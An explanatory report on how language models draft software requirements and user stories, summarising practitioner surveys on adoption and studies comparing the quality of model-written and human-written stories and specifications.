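# Language models and the writing of software specifications and user stories: effects on quality, checking and engineers' skills

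## What are specifications and user stories, and what changes when a language model drafts them?

Requirements engineering is the work of finding out what a software system should do, analysing it, writing it down, checking it and managing later changes. It produces specifications of several hundred pages in some projects and a list of one-sentence user stories in others. Software engineers and product owners (the team members who decide what to build next) now often have these documents drafted by a large language model, a system trained on text that generates text from a prompt. The documents may also be given to a coding agent, a model that plans, writes, runs and changes code with little human intervention. A mistake in a document can then end up in a working product after very few people have looked at it.

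### Requirements, specifications and user stories

The field's international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need along with its constraints and conditions. Functional requirements describe behaviour, such as a web shop sending a customer a link, and non-functional requirements describe qualities such as speed or security. Burkin (2023), in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, notes that people tend to describe these qualities in general words like "fast" or "secure", which makes them hard to check.

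A specification is a document that collects a system's requirements, usually along with its purpose, scope, interfaces to other systems, and underlying assumptions and definitions. A functional specification focuses on how the system responds to each action a user or another system might take.

Requirements engineers or business analysts often write these documents. In many agile teams, product owners write them, and in small teams the developers write some or all of the requirements. A wider group reads them. Developers and architects design from the text, testers write test cases from it, managers use it to plan releases, technical writers base the manual on it, and security engineers use it to work out what needs protecting.

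Agile teams, which build in short rounds and change their plans as they learn, keep a backlog, an ordered list of work still to do. Most entries are user stories, short requirements in the form "As a [role], I want [action], so that [benefit]". Acceptance criteria go with each story. They are the conditions that must hold for it to count as correctly implemented. A simple case:

> As a registered customer, I want to reset my password by email, so that I can get back into my account.
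>
> - The reset link expires after 30 minutes.
> - The reset link works once.

*Documenting User Stories* (Garcia, Depollo and colleagues, 2025) calls the sentence form the Connextra template and pairs it with a second fixed form for behaviour, "given a starting condition, when the user acts, then a result follows". In that form, the first criterion becomes "given a link that is 31 minutes old, when the customer opens it, then the system refuses it". A functional specification of the same feature could run to a page or more. It would cover what happens when nobody has registered the address, whether a second request cancels the first link, and whether a reset logs the customer out on other devices.

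User stories leave all this out by design. Bill Wake, writing in 2003 about Extreme Programming, an early agile method, passes on Ron Jeffries's description of a story as a card, a conversation and a confirmation. The card holds the sentence, the customer and programmer work out the details in the conversation, and the confirmation is a set of tests. A coding agent may have only the card, which leaves out most of the story.

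### What a mistake costs

The usual argument for writing these documents carefully is that mistakes become more expensive to fix over time. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) quotes the software author Steve McConnell's reasoning that one changed sentence in a specification can require changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user documentation. In the password story, replacing "by email" with "by text message" takes a few seconds on the card. After release, the same change may mean collecting phone numbers, paying for a messaging service, and rewriting the tests and help pages.

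Boehm and Basili wrote in their *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times more expensive than doing so during requirements and design. When Menzies and colleagues traced such claims, nearly every citation led to a 1981 book by Boehm and related works. The book's cost curve is based on large systems from the 1970s, and the original studies did not publish their data points. A much later table listed nine supporting studies, but only one used real project data and four were fictitious examples.

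Menzies and colleagues then tested the idea on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. A requirements defect took a median of 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review, 10 in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. The differences between these times were not statistically significant. Across all the phases they compared, they found one significant increase, by a factor of three.

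That does not settle the matter, because the data stop before delivery, whereas Boehm and Basili's factor of 100 concerns problems found after it (although the older studies reported steep rises before delivery too). Every project also used the Team Software Process, which involves a lot of personal and peer review, and the teams had removed 44% of defects before coding. Burkin's reading seems fair. Early fixes are generally cheaper, and the gap is probably widest once an error has reached the architecture, contracts or live data, but its size depends on the process and the kind of system. All these figures predate coding agents, which can rewrite a feature quickly.

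### Three yardsticks of quality

INVEST is the loosest of the three checklists that matter most here. Wake coined the acronym to describe a good story, which is independent of other stories, negotiable in its details, valuable to the customer, estimable, small and testable. Testability matters most in practice, because anyone who writes a card implicitly promises to understand the wish well enough to write a test for it. The password story does well because a developer could probably build it in a few days, and a tester needs only a clock and a second click to check it. In a later XP123 essay, *All You Need is INVEST?*, Wake concluded that the checklist is not enough because teams still need the conversation.

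The Quality User Story framework is stricter, with 13 criteria. Eight apply to a single story:

- well-formed: it has at least a role and an action;
- atomic: it concerns one feature;
- minimal: it carries no extra notes;
- conceptually sound: the "so that" part gives a reason and does not hide a further feature;
- problem-oriented: it leaves the solution open;
- unambiguous;
- a full sentence;
- estimatable: a team can judge the effort.

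The other five criteria apply to a whole set of stories, which should be unique, free of conflicts, uniform in format, independent and, taken together, complete. *AI-Generated User Stories* (Santos, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a breach, in which a cinephile's request to filter the catalogue by genre and director puts two stories into one sentence. The paper's scoring uses seven of the 13 criteria, leaving out problem orientation and all five set criteria, so a high score on "the framework" can cover only part of it. The password story passes all eight single-story criteria, though a strict reader might object that "by email" already specifies a solution.

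ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 lists nine characteristics of an individual requirement. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for checking requirements against the standard, divides them into six that a reviewer can judge from the sentence alone and three that need information about the project.

| Characteristic | Meaning | What a reviewer of the password story needs |
|---|---|---|
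| Appropriate | Right level of detail, no needless design constraints | The text |
| Complete | Understandable without further explanation | The text |
| Conforming | Follows the agreed template and style | The text and the template |
| Singular | One capability only | The text |
| Unambiguous | One possible interpretation | The text |
| Verifiable | Inspection, analysis, demonstration or test can confirm it | The text and its criteria |
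| Correct | Accurately represents the stakeholder's need | Customers: what actually locks them out? |
| Feasible | Achievable within technical, cost and schedule limits | Developers: does the mail arrive within 30 minutes? |
| Necessary | Its removal would leave a deficiency | The support desk: would anyone miss it? |

The standard makes the same distinction between verification and validation. Verifying requirements confirms that they are well-formed, and validating them confirms that they define the system the stakeholders intended. Form quality is therefore whether a requirement is well written, and content quality is whether it is true to what the users need. INCOSE, the systems engineering body, likewise says that a correct requirement statement must accurately represent the need it came from, so checking correctness requires going back to that need.

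Suppose the shop sells to businesses and customers register with their work addresses. Most of the people who get locked out work for firms that have merged or changed their name, so the reset link goes to a mailbox that no longer exists. The story still meets every criterion of form, and the feature meets both acceptance criteria in testing, but these customers stay locked out. Checking whether the story is valuable, the V in INVEST, could catch the error, but only if someone asks a customer.

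Burkin gives a formula, taken from earlier work on requirements, that locates the fault:

*SofReq, Asm, Dom ⊨ SysReq*

The requirement on the software, the assumptions about its surroundings and the facts of the domain must together guarantee the result people want from the whole system. In Burkin's example, a train's software commands the doors shut whenever the measured speed is above zero, but this keeps them shut in motion only if the speed sensor and the door mechanism work. In the shop, the software is required to send a working link to the stored address so that the customer can get back in, which assumes that the customer can read mail there. That assumption is false, so the guarantee fails even if the software meets its requirement. A reviewer who reads only the story will not find the assumption there.

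### How a model drafts the document

Drafting starts with source material. For *Using AI Agents in Software Requirements*, Helfrich and Regino (2025) had 246 minutes of interviews with 28 potential users of a habit-tracking app, with names replaced by random numbers, and nine reports on competing products. A product owner may have much less, perhaps three lines from a meeting saying that support is swamped with forgotten-password calls, customers should be able to reset their passwords by email, and the reset link shouldn't stay live forever. Notes like these have gaps before a model is given them. Garcia and colleagues write that the standard difficulties of gathering requirements include knowledge that people find hard to put into words and stakeholders who contradict one another. If two people in the meeting disagreed and the notes record no decision, the model's draft has to either follow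 one of them or blur the difference.

The user then writes a prompt. Helfrich and Regino's simplest prompt was one line: "Create a software requirements specification from the provided elicitation data." In a longer version, they told the model to act as a thorough requirements engineer, use a fixed story template, and start with very large stories before dividing them into small ones. For the most elaborate version, they wrote an instruction file with four parts: the role, the task (with definitions of terms such as "stakeholder" and "verifiable"), the steps to follow, and worked examples.

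Santos and colleagues use a prompt with seven parts: an introduction to the activity, the product vision, the users and their actions, the template, the quality criteria, a few example stories, and the request itself. The prompt contains a short description of the product instead of interview records, so the model has to fill in more. Quality criteria in a prompt mostly affect the form of the answer, because an instruction to be "correct" adds no facts about the customers.

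The model then generates the draft piece by piece as a plausible continuation of everything in the prompt. If the template has a place for acceptance criteria, the model will normally fill it. From the three lines of meeting notes, it could well produce exactly the password story above. The notes include email and the idea that the link should expire, but not the 30-minute limit or the single use. The model guessed those. The guesses may be good, since plenty of websites have similar rules, but nobody at the shop decided on them, and in the draft they look just like the details that somebody did decide on. The 30-minute limit already counts as a hallucination under the usual broad definition, which is plausible model output that is false or has no basis in the material supplied. Human analysts guess too, but they usually know which details are guesses.

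One remedy is to have the model ask about details missing from the source material, such as how long the link should last or who may change the email address on an account. Inthongsuk and colleagues build some of this restraint into their tool. Its assessment prompts forbid the model to introduce numbers or conditions absent from the original requirement, and without project documents it reports correctness, feasibility and necessity as undetermined. However, its rewriting step can add an observable acceptance condition to a requirement that lacked one, and that condition is also a guess if the source doesn't contain it. The model may also miss necessary questions. Nothing in the meeting notes hints at dead mailboxes, so it may never ask the question that would fix the password story.

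A person then edits the draft, takes the open questions to the people who can answer them, and accepts or rejects each item. The result counts as model-written if the model drafted most of the text, however much the person changed afterwards. The hard part of this step is spotting small differences. For example, "expires after 30 minutes" and "expires after 300 minutes" differ by one character. The tool from Inthongsuk and colleagues scores how similar each rewrite is to the original, but they warn that high similarity cannot rule out an inserted negation or an altered number.

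The last step is the handover. Stories go into the backlog, and specifications go to developers or, in spec-driven development, to a coding agent that builds from them. A developer who wonders about the 30 minutes can ask the product owner. An agent may also ask, if its set-up allows that, but it may instead build what is written and write a test to match, so the guess becomes part of the product and the test passes.

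A team that works this way every week will come to rely on the model, which can mean dependence, over-reliance or deskilling. Dependence is routinely relying on a tool because it is useful, while still using judgment. For example, a product owner may always start from a model's draft but still ask where the 30 minutes came from. Over-reliance is trusting a tool beyond what it can do, and so checking its output too little. Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work that would exercise it. For example, a junior analyst may never learn to ask customers whether they can still open their old mail.

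## How widely do software engineers use language models for requirements work?

About six in ten respondents to surveys on the subject say they use a language model for some part of requirements work. The detailed surveys are small and rely on volunteers, and most of the answers date from late 2024 and 2025, which is old for this technology. These surveys are better evidence of what people use the models for than of how many people use them.

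### Three surveys of practitioners

Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed survey in *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE*. They ran it with a working group of the International Requirements Engineering Board, a professional body. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they recruited participants through their own contacts, LinkedIn, the board's newsletter and a German Informatics Society mailing list. About 130 people started the questionnaire and 57 finished it, and the analysis includes partial responses. Most were experienced specialists, and 63 had more than ten years in requirements engineering. Most were also in Europe (116), and 74 worked for large companies.

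The question was whether they had ever used generative AI, a term that includes language models, for each of five activities.

| Activity | Share who had used generative AI for it |
|---|---|
| Specification and modelling | 66% |
| Elicitation (finding out what people need) | about 59% |
| Analysis and negotiation | about 42% |
| Validation and quality assurance | 39% |
| Requirements management | 14% |

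Within specification, respondents thought the models were most useful for setting up a document's structure and writing a first draft, and saw little harm in either. Opinions on acceptance criteria were a bit more mixed, with some respondents praising the models for generating them and others complaining that some were dubious. The 30-minute limit that the model made up for the password story could easily be an example of a dubious criterion.

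When asked about validation, respondents rated the models as useful for finding inconsistencies and unclear or incomplete requirements, but were more divided about using them to validate requirements against what stakeholders need. This split matches the distinction between form and content quality fairly closely. That makes sense, because a model can find a contradiction between two requirements by reading the text, but the dead mailboxes in the password example don't appear there.

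Respondents could also pick up to three threats or limitations, and they chose hallucinations and over-reliance most often. Ethical and legal concerns were the most common reason for not using the tools, followed by lack of knowledge, too little support from the organisation, and poor results.

Rani, Berntsson Svensson and Feldt (2025), in *AI for Requirements Engineering*, surveyed a different group, which they recruited through Slack groups, LinkedIn groups and personal contacts. The survey was open for 84 days in 2025. Of the 55 respondents, 17 were software developers, 12 were project leads or managers, and only one had the title of requirements engineer. Thirty-two respondents (58.2%) used AI for requirements work.

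Rani and colleagues also asked who makes the decisions in each of several dozen requirements techniques. Human–AI collaboration accounted for 54.4% of the techniques and full automation for 5.4%. In most of the rest, people made the decisions alone. "Collaboration" here means any interaction in which both the person and the AI contribute to the result. It includes a product owner who rewrites a model's whole draft as well as one who fixes a typo and approves it, so we can't infer from the 54.4% who did most of the thinking.

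In the same survey, 26 of the 32 users said that a person reviews and approves the AI's suggestions, and 22 said they check AI-generated requirements for accuracy. Only 12 keep records of which requirements the AI generated. Without such a record, a developer who later wonders about the 30-minute limit has no easy way to find out that a model supplied it.

The smallest survey focuses most closely on user stories. For *Adoption of LLMs in Requirements Engineering* (2025), Santos, Steinmacher and colleagues surveyed 21 professionals, including six product owners, six developers and four requirements analysts. They recruited respondents over 14 days through LinkedIn posts and direct invitations, and 18 of the 21 worked for companies in the Brazilian city of Manaus. The paper's main reported finding is that two thirds already use language models at work, but that figure covers only the 12 respondents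 who write user stories, 8 of whom use the models. Six of those eight have the model generate the stories.

These users liked the speed, the uniform format and the supply of ideas. They disliked how generic the stories could be when the model had little information about the project. One respondent feared that the tools could make product owners and analysts "lazy or dependent", and another said that some professionals copy ChatGPT's suggestions without considering their own context. Both worries are about people's judgment and would still apply if the drafts improved.

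Three of the four non-users gave confidentiality as their reason, and one didn't know whether using the tools would break Brazil's data protection law. A model needs project details to write a specific story, but the law or company rules may forbid sharing them. One respondent described having to mask information without losing the context, and said that the restrictions can lead to generic stories. Nine of the 12 story writers also named a lack of clear information about users' needs as a main challenge, which a model can't fix by writing stories faster.

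### What the larger surveys add

The best large-sample figure for specifications comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme on how software teams perform. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents rated how much they had relied on AI in the previous three months for a list of tasks, with separate items for "Creating specifications", "Analyzing requirements" and "Writing documentation". The questionnaire dates from around May 2025, since it describes ChatGPT as about 30 months old.

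BestHub's *How AI is Revolutionizing Software Development* reports that 56% of DORA's respondents relied on AI for creating specifications, 62% for creating test cases, 64% for writing documentation and 71% for writing new code. kt.team's *Simple is not easy* adds a figure of 49% for analysing requirements, and notes that each percentage covers only respondents whose work includes that task. AI use was therefore lower for specifications than for code in 2025, but not by much. The 56% is close to the 58.2% from Rani and colleagues, although the two questions differ enough that this may be a coincidence.

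Newer surveys have less on requirements. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) summarises answers that more than 30,000 people gave over seven weeks. Developers who work with AI mainly use it to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%), and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The summary gives no figure for writing requirements, but 85% named project goals and requirements among the best sources of trusted context for AI. Many developers apparently want their tools to have good requirements to work from, whether a person or a model wrote them.

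Stack Overflow's figures also show that older surveys are going out of date quickly. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in the 2025 survey. If use in requirements work has also grown, even by less, the 66% that Hess and colleagues found for specification in the winter of 2024–25 is probably now too low. This is a guess, because no survey has yet repeated their questions.

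### What engineers actually asked for

Chat logs record how people use a tool, whereas people asked about it may misremember or describe their habits as more modern or more careful than they are. *Use of LLMs in Requirements Engineering* (Siqueira, Assumpção and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from Opus Software, a custom software company that built its own chat platform to keep corporate data off free AI tools. Twelve software engineers, all with some requirements duties, had produced 680 chats with versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers drew 102 at random, covering April 2024 to April 2025, and judged 22 of them to be about requirements engineering.

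That is about one in five chats, among people whose job includes requirements work. A survey would probably count most of the twelve people as users, but it wouldn't show that most of their chats were about something else.

The requests varied a lot. In two chats, engineers asked for user stories with acceptance criteria, and in two they asked the model to validate requirements against good practice. There was one request each to identify stakeholders, suggest questions for a client, and write a complete specification. Engineers also asked for estimates of the effort an activity would take, context diagrams, which show a system and what surrounds it, and summaries of texts such as transcripts of requirements meetings. In three chats, they asked the model to explain a concept. Most of the conceptual questions came from one engineer, who seemed less experienced than the others.

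Siqueira and colleagues compared these requests with a list of the 50 most frequent uses of language models in requirements engineering. Only ten of the 50 appeared in the chats, and the engineers made 14 kinds of request that weren't on the list. The researchers conclude that real use often differs from commonly reported use. Their evidence for this is weak because they made the list by asking Gemini and ChatGPT which requests the chatbots received most often, then having Claude merge the answers. Chatbots can't normally look up and count other users' requests, so the models most likely generated a plausible list. The researchers acknowledge that the listed requests may not be the most popular.

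A comparison with the surveys is more useful and shows a smaller mismatch. Summarising was the most common request outside the list of 50, but respondents to the survey by Hess and colleagues had already mentioned using AI to summarise large documents. The remaining gap is the use of models as tutors. Surveys that divide requirements work into elicitation, analysis, specification and validation have no obvious category for a junior engineer's question about what a term means. DORA's list of tasks includes explaining concepts, and 62% of its respondents relied on AI for this.

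Twenty-two chats from one company are limited evidence. Only one person matched them to the list, and five of the twelve matches came from a single long chat. The researchers also don't know how much the engineers used the answers in their projects.

### Why the percentages differ

Much of the variation between the surveys' figures comes from differences in their questions. Hess and colleagues asked whether people had used generative AI for an activity, so someone who tried it once in 2023 and stopped counts the same as someone who uses it every day. DORA's question covers the last three months. Santos and colleagues asked about professional activities in general before asking about stories. A product owner who once tried a model for a specification, but now uses one only for emails, would count as a user in the Hess and Santos surveys but not for DORA's specification item.

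The reported figures also depend on how people summarise the answers. BestHub writes that 65% of DORA's respondents "heavily rely" on AI. According to kt.team's breakdown, that total combines the 37% of respondents who rely on it to a moderate extent, the 20% who rely on it significantly and the 8% who rely on it to a very great extent. Counting only the last two groups as relying "heavily" would give 28%.

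The surveys also differ in who answers them. Hess and colleagues recruited partly through the LinkedIn account of a group on AI in requirements engineering, whose followers are presumably more interested in AI than most. Rani and colleagues warn that their sample may contain too many enthusiasts. Job titles differ too. DORA's list includes business analysts and product managers, but a requirements engineer or product owner would have to choose "Other" or the nearest match.

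Small samples also make these results less precise. Even if the 55 people in the survey by Rani and colleagues were a random sample, the 58.2% figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Among the 12 story writers in the Brazilian survey, one different answer would change the result by eight percentage points.

Different years of the same survey aren't always safe to compare. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow asked about AI in people's "development process" until 2025 and about AI "in your role at work" in 2026. In 2026 Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so tracking professionals requires a different definition for that year.

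None of these percentages is an estimate for all software engineers, or for everyone who writes requirements. Such an estimate would require something like a list of those people, a random sample from it, and a record of how many refused. Hess and colleagues say that no single channel reaches a representative sample of their target group, and they couldn't calculate an exact response rate because their invitations were public. A larger survey doesn't solve the problem. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and even 30,000 volunteers can differ systematically from engineers in general.

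### Do people use models more for drafting than for checking?

The 66% for specification and 39% for validation suggest that engineers have models write requirements much more often than they have models check them. Surveys of coding and documentation give some indirect support. ADMIN Magazine's *Sonar Survey Shows How Developers Rank AI’s Effectiveness* reports that 74% of developers used AI to write documentation and 55% used it for code review. They rated it far more effective for documentation (74%) than for code review (47%). SlashData's *AI in the developer workflow* finds that developers rely on AI most for documentation, code comments and test generation. But these findings are not about checking requirements, and the direct evidence is much less consistent.

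| Source | Drafting | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Hess and colleagues | 66% had used AI for specification | 39% had used it for validation |
| Rani and colleagues | 15 of 32 users often use AI for specification | 14 of 32 often use it for validation |
| Siqueira and colleagues | 2 chats asked for user stories | 2 chats asked for validation |
| BestHub, on DORA | 56% for specifications, 71% for new code | 56% for code review |
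| ADMIN Magazine, on Sonar | 74% for documentation | 55% for code review |

The 27-point gap that Hess and colleagues found is too large to be due to chance, even if only the 57 people who finished had answered both questions. Enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain it either, since enthusiasts would presumably use AI more for both tasks. But part of the gap could arise because some people who write specifications leave validation to a colleague, and so have no occasion to use a model for it. DORA avoids this problem by counting only people whose work includes the task.

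In the survey by Rani and colleagues, though, respondents report using AI almost as much for validation as for specification. Only one more user reports frequent use for specification than for validation. One of the 32 never uses AI for specification, and three never use it for validation. Reported use is similar even though respondents were somewhat warier about validation, where 32% thought that AI could offer insights but not directly help with decisions, against 22% for specification.

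Whether drafting is more common than validation in the chat logs depends on what counts as drafting. If only user stories count, the two tie at two chats each. If acceptance criteria, full specifications, context diagrams, glossaries and similar documents also count, drafting is well ahead, but a long chat can then be counted several times.

The pattern is plausible, but only one survey of requirements work shows it strongly. It is safer to say that engineers use models for drafting at least as often as for checking.

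"Validation" in these surveys means using AI to help check requirements, whoever drafted them, so even a large gap between AI use for specification and for validation wouldn't show that people neglect to check what the model wrote. An engineer who has a model write the password story and then takes it to three customers counts as using AI for specification but not for validation, even though asking customers is a better check than any second prompt. The 26 users who told Rani and colleagues that a person reviews the AI's suggestions may be doing something similar, or they may only be skimming the draft before approving it.

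## How good are the specifications and user stories that language models write?

Language models write user stories that read about as well as people's, and sometimes better, but the content is less reliable. People who know the project find stories outside its scope, acceptance criteria it doesn't need, and gaps where the source documents lacked information. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models released between 2023 and early 2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Better models should make some of these errors less often, but not those caused by information the model isn't given.

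### How well written are the stories?

Santos and colleagues gave their seven-part prompt to 24 software engineering students, six of whom already worked in the field. The students used it with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to generate 457 user stories for systems they had thought up in teams. According to the paper's abstract, 87.5% of the stories met more than 75% of the quality criteria. In the results section, though, the figure is for sets of stories, with 21 of the 24 sets generated from the original prompt scoring at least 75%. A set's score is the percentage of checks its stories passed, with seven checks per story, so a score of 75% means nearly two failed checks per story on average. The average set scored 82%, or slightly more than one failed check per story.

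Five of the six teams then rewrote the prompt, which didn't help much. The new prompts averaged 82%, while the teams' best original sets averaged 87%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favoured the original sets, because it used only the best of each team's several earlier attempts. One team replaced the quality criteria with business rules, defined roles and a fuller description of the product, and its score still rose slightly.

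Comparing models with experienced professionals is a harder test than using a checklist. In *From Reviews to Requirements*, Sakib, Akhand and colleagues (2026) had three models turn 1,000 reviews of health apps into user stories, one per review. Two agile experts wrote stories from a smaller number of reviews. Three freelance professionals then rated 400 stories, 100 from the experts and 300 from the models, without knowing their source. Stories from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from around the start of 2025, averaged 4.53 out of 5. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 4.45 or 4.49, depending on the prompt, and the experts averaged 4.39. These gaps are small, but Gemini was ahead on all four scales: readability, understandability, specificity and technical aspects.

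GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the "As a [role]" template about half the time when the prompt contained no example stories, and almost always when it contained two.

Professional analysts don't always follow the formal rules for user stories either. In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification in an IT Consulting Company*, Pasquale, Piemontese and colleagues (2025) compared model-written stories and functional specifications with those that analysts at the consultancy Fincons had written for the same part of a real product. They ran the study in the summer of 2024. An automatic checker found formal defects in 7 of the analysts' 19 stories, 2 of GPT-4o's 20 and 1 of Llama 3 70B's 14. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than the analysts, with defects in 7 of its 13 stories.

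The same checker gave very different results for ten models from 2023 and 2024. Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, used it on 14,540 stories and found defects in 2% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% of those from its predecessor, Claude 3 Sonnet. The most common defect was an "and" that joined two needs in one story. Stronger models didn't always write fewer defective stories, since GPT-4's defect rate was 21% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 17%. The journal paper followed a 2025 preprint on the same ten models.

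### What do the models leave out?

To find out how much the models missed, Quattrocchi and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment about a system for running summer camps. In the original, 30 students each held two 15-minute interviews with a fictitious customer and then wrote 50 to 60 stories. The customer answered from a list of 53 stories that experts had written for the system. In the new version, 30 copies of each model replaced the students, and another copy played the customer, with the expert stories in its prompt.

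Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet each covered 96% of the expert stories, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 53% for the students. An expert story counted as covered if at least one generated story was similar enough to it, as measured by software that converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares them.

This result probably overstates how well the models did. The model playing the customer could repeat the expert stories almost word for word, whereas the students had to take notes on what a person told them. The software also gives higher scores to similar wording. It measured an average overlap of only 1.4% between two students' lists, even though both students had interviewed the same customer about the same camps, so it must often have counted the same need, worded differently, as two needs.

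The scores also seem to combine all 30 runs, because each corresponds to a whole number of the 53 expert stories (51 of 53 for the two Claude models). That would give 1,500 stories to search for a match, while a product owner usually has one draft of perhaps 50. The expert stories are also public, so the models' training data may have included them.

In the camp experiment, the customer had an answer to everything on the list, but the documents at Fincons had gaps. Pasquale and colleagues gave the models the same two slide decks and minutes of several meetings that the analysts had used. The stories were for a feature that lets media companies check when and where they may show a film. No model produced a counterpart to at least three of the analysts' stories. The researchers attribute this to missing or sparse information in the documents, since analysts also have knowledge that nobody has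 written down.

The set-up may have caused further losses. Two of the three models could take in only about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) at a time, so the researchers first had each model summarise the documents. They instructed it to leave out dates and details such as locations and countries, which seems risky for a feature about when and where films may be shown. They also ran each model 30 times and kept the stories that came up most often. This removes odd results but could remove a correct story that appeared in only one run.

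The analyst who wrote the original documents reviewed a representative sample of the models' work. The text was coherent, but she found that the high-level specification read like a checklist and the functional specification lacked the technical depth needed for development. The researchers point out that she may have been biased towards her own work. But she was the only person in the company who knew enough to assess the documents.

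Two of the researchers rated the stories for clarity, specificity and similar qualities, and rejected 3 of the analysts' 19 and 4 of GPT-4o's 20. The two sets differed little on those criteria, even though GPT-4o's stories left out some of the analysts' requirements.

### What do the models add?

The opposite error is writing a requirement that nobody wanted. In *LLM-Assisted Requirements Engineering in Agile MDD*, Spijkman, Molenkamp and colleagues looked for this error at fizor., a Dutch consultancy. The company builds software on low-code platforms, which replace much of the programming with models and ready-made parts. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o, based on a 2024 model, the functional design documents for four warehouse systems and kept its first answer each time. Members of each project team, including two of the paper's authors, then rated 15 stories about one process, such as repairs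 or order picking.

About three quarters of the time, raters agreed that the story was in scope, and equally often they agreed that it could have gone into the specification as it was. They judged the story out of scope about a quarter of the time, and 40% of the time in one project. That is a lot, given that the model had a finished design document to work from, far more than the three lines of notes behind the password story.

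The acceptance criteria did worse. On average, respondents marked a criterion as correct, meaning that the project needed it, in 62% of ratings, and as relevant to its story in 61%. They marked it as both in only 37%, although some may have ticked one box and moved on. For example, to a story about mechanics recording the root cause of a defect, ChatGPT added the plausible criterion that repair reports must include this information, although reports weren't part of the project.

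Other additions involved the wrong roles or described an old way of working. Respondents commented that the roles in the stories didn't match those in the application. They also disagreed sharply about a story in which a printer operator prints task sheets, possibly because the old process ran on paper and the new application doesn't need the sheets. In the study by Santos and colleagues, one student also found an actor in the stories whom nobody had asked for.

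These ratings have no human baseline, so they show that a model's draft needs correcting but not that a person would have written a better one. The team members might also have rejected some of a colleague's stories, especially if that colleague had only read the design document.

Only one of the studies, *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026), directly scored whether models invented content. The researchers had five open models write specifications from 90 app reviews. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small enough to run on an ordinary workstation. The researchers also tested the much stronger GPT-5.5, but only on finding and explaining links between project goals and developers' discussions, not on writing specifications.

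One evaluator scored the specifications from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Clarity averaged 3.8. Fidelity, which the evaluator scored lower when more of the requirements were fabricated, averaged about 3. Four of the five models scored exactly 3 for fidelity with all five types of prompt, while their clarity scores varied between 3 and 5. The smallest model, Phi-3 Mini, wrote the least clear text but usually had the highest fidelity. Clear writing was therefore a poor guide to whether the requirements had come from the reviews, although one person's whole-number scores are fairly rough evidence.

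### Six kinds of error

Most of the defects reported in these studies fall into six groups. The table shows how each could appear in a model's draft of the password feature.

| Error | Example in the password feature | Studies that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented requirement | The customer must answer a security question, although nobody at the shop asked for one. | Spijkman and colleagues, Dąbrowski and colleagues |
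| Missing requirement | The draft has no way back in for customers who have lost access to their mailbox. | Pasquale and colleagues |
| Vague or absent benefit | "…so that I have a better experience", or no "so that" at all. | Quattrocchi and colleagues |
| Several needs in one story | "I want to reset my password and change my email address." | Quattrocchi and colleagues, Santos and colleagues |
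| Overlapping stories | One story is about resetting a forgotten password and another about regaining access by email. | Pasquale and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues |
| Generic content | "The system handles reset requests securely and efficiently." | Pasquale and colleagues |

The 30-minute limit is also an invented requirement, but it is harder to spot than the security question because the notes did call for some kind of limit.

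Many of the lowest scores in the camp experiment went to stories that didn't give a reason for the feature. Quattrocchi and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade each story from 1 to 3 on five criteria, and they counted a story as rejected if it got a 1 on any of them. By that rule, 9% of the experts' stories were rejected, 15% of the students', 63% of GPT-4's and 77% of GPT-3.5's. A story that gave no reason for the feature got a 1 for clarity of rationale. GPT-3.5's stories averaged 1.25 on that criterion, so at least about three quarters of them must have got a 1. Almost all its rejected stories must therefore have lacked a reason.

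The user can tell the model to end every story with a "so that" clause, but the model may fill it with a generic reason. "So that I can access my account" is true of almost any login feature, whereas "so that I don't have to call support" comes from the shop's actual problem.

Overlap can come from repetition or from splitting stories too finely. At Fincons, GPT-3.5 often produced slightly different versions of the same requirement. GPT-4o turned one of the analysts' stories about searching into six, with different roles and search filters. Small stories are usually easier to build and test, but Pasquale and colleagues note that the splitting sometimes scattered one feature across several stories.

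Sakib and colleagues also report that the models' stories were less unique and less independent than the experts'. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the scores came from a trained classifier that assessed one story at a time, and duplicates can't be identified without comparing stories. Some overlap was also unavoidable, because every review had to become a story and different users often complain about the same thing.

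Content is usually generic because the model has information about the type of product but not the particular project. The analyst at Fincons complained of stories that listed features without specifying exactly what to build. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) summarises earlier work in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, wrote better requirements when it had more information about the project.

### Why is the form better than the content?

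A language model can write well-formed requirements using only the prompt and its training, because the template and quality criteria fit on a page and the training data contain many examples. To get the content right, it also needs facts about the particular shop or warehouse the software is for, and these may be in an old email or may never have been written down.

The template can make the content worse, because the model tends to fill every space in it. A team that asks for four criteria per story will probably get four, even if the notes support only one. The extra three make the story look more complete, so a reviewer who checks only the form may prefer it.

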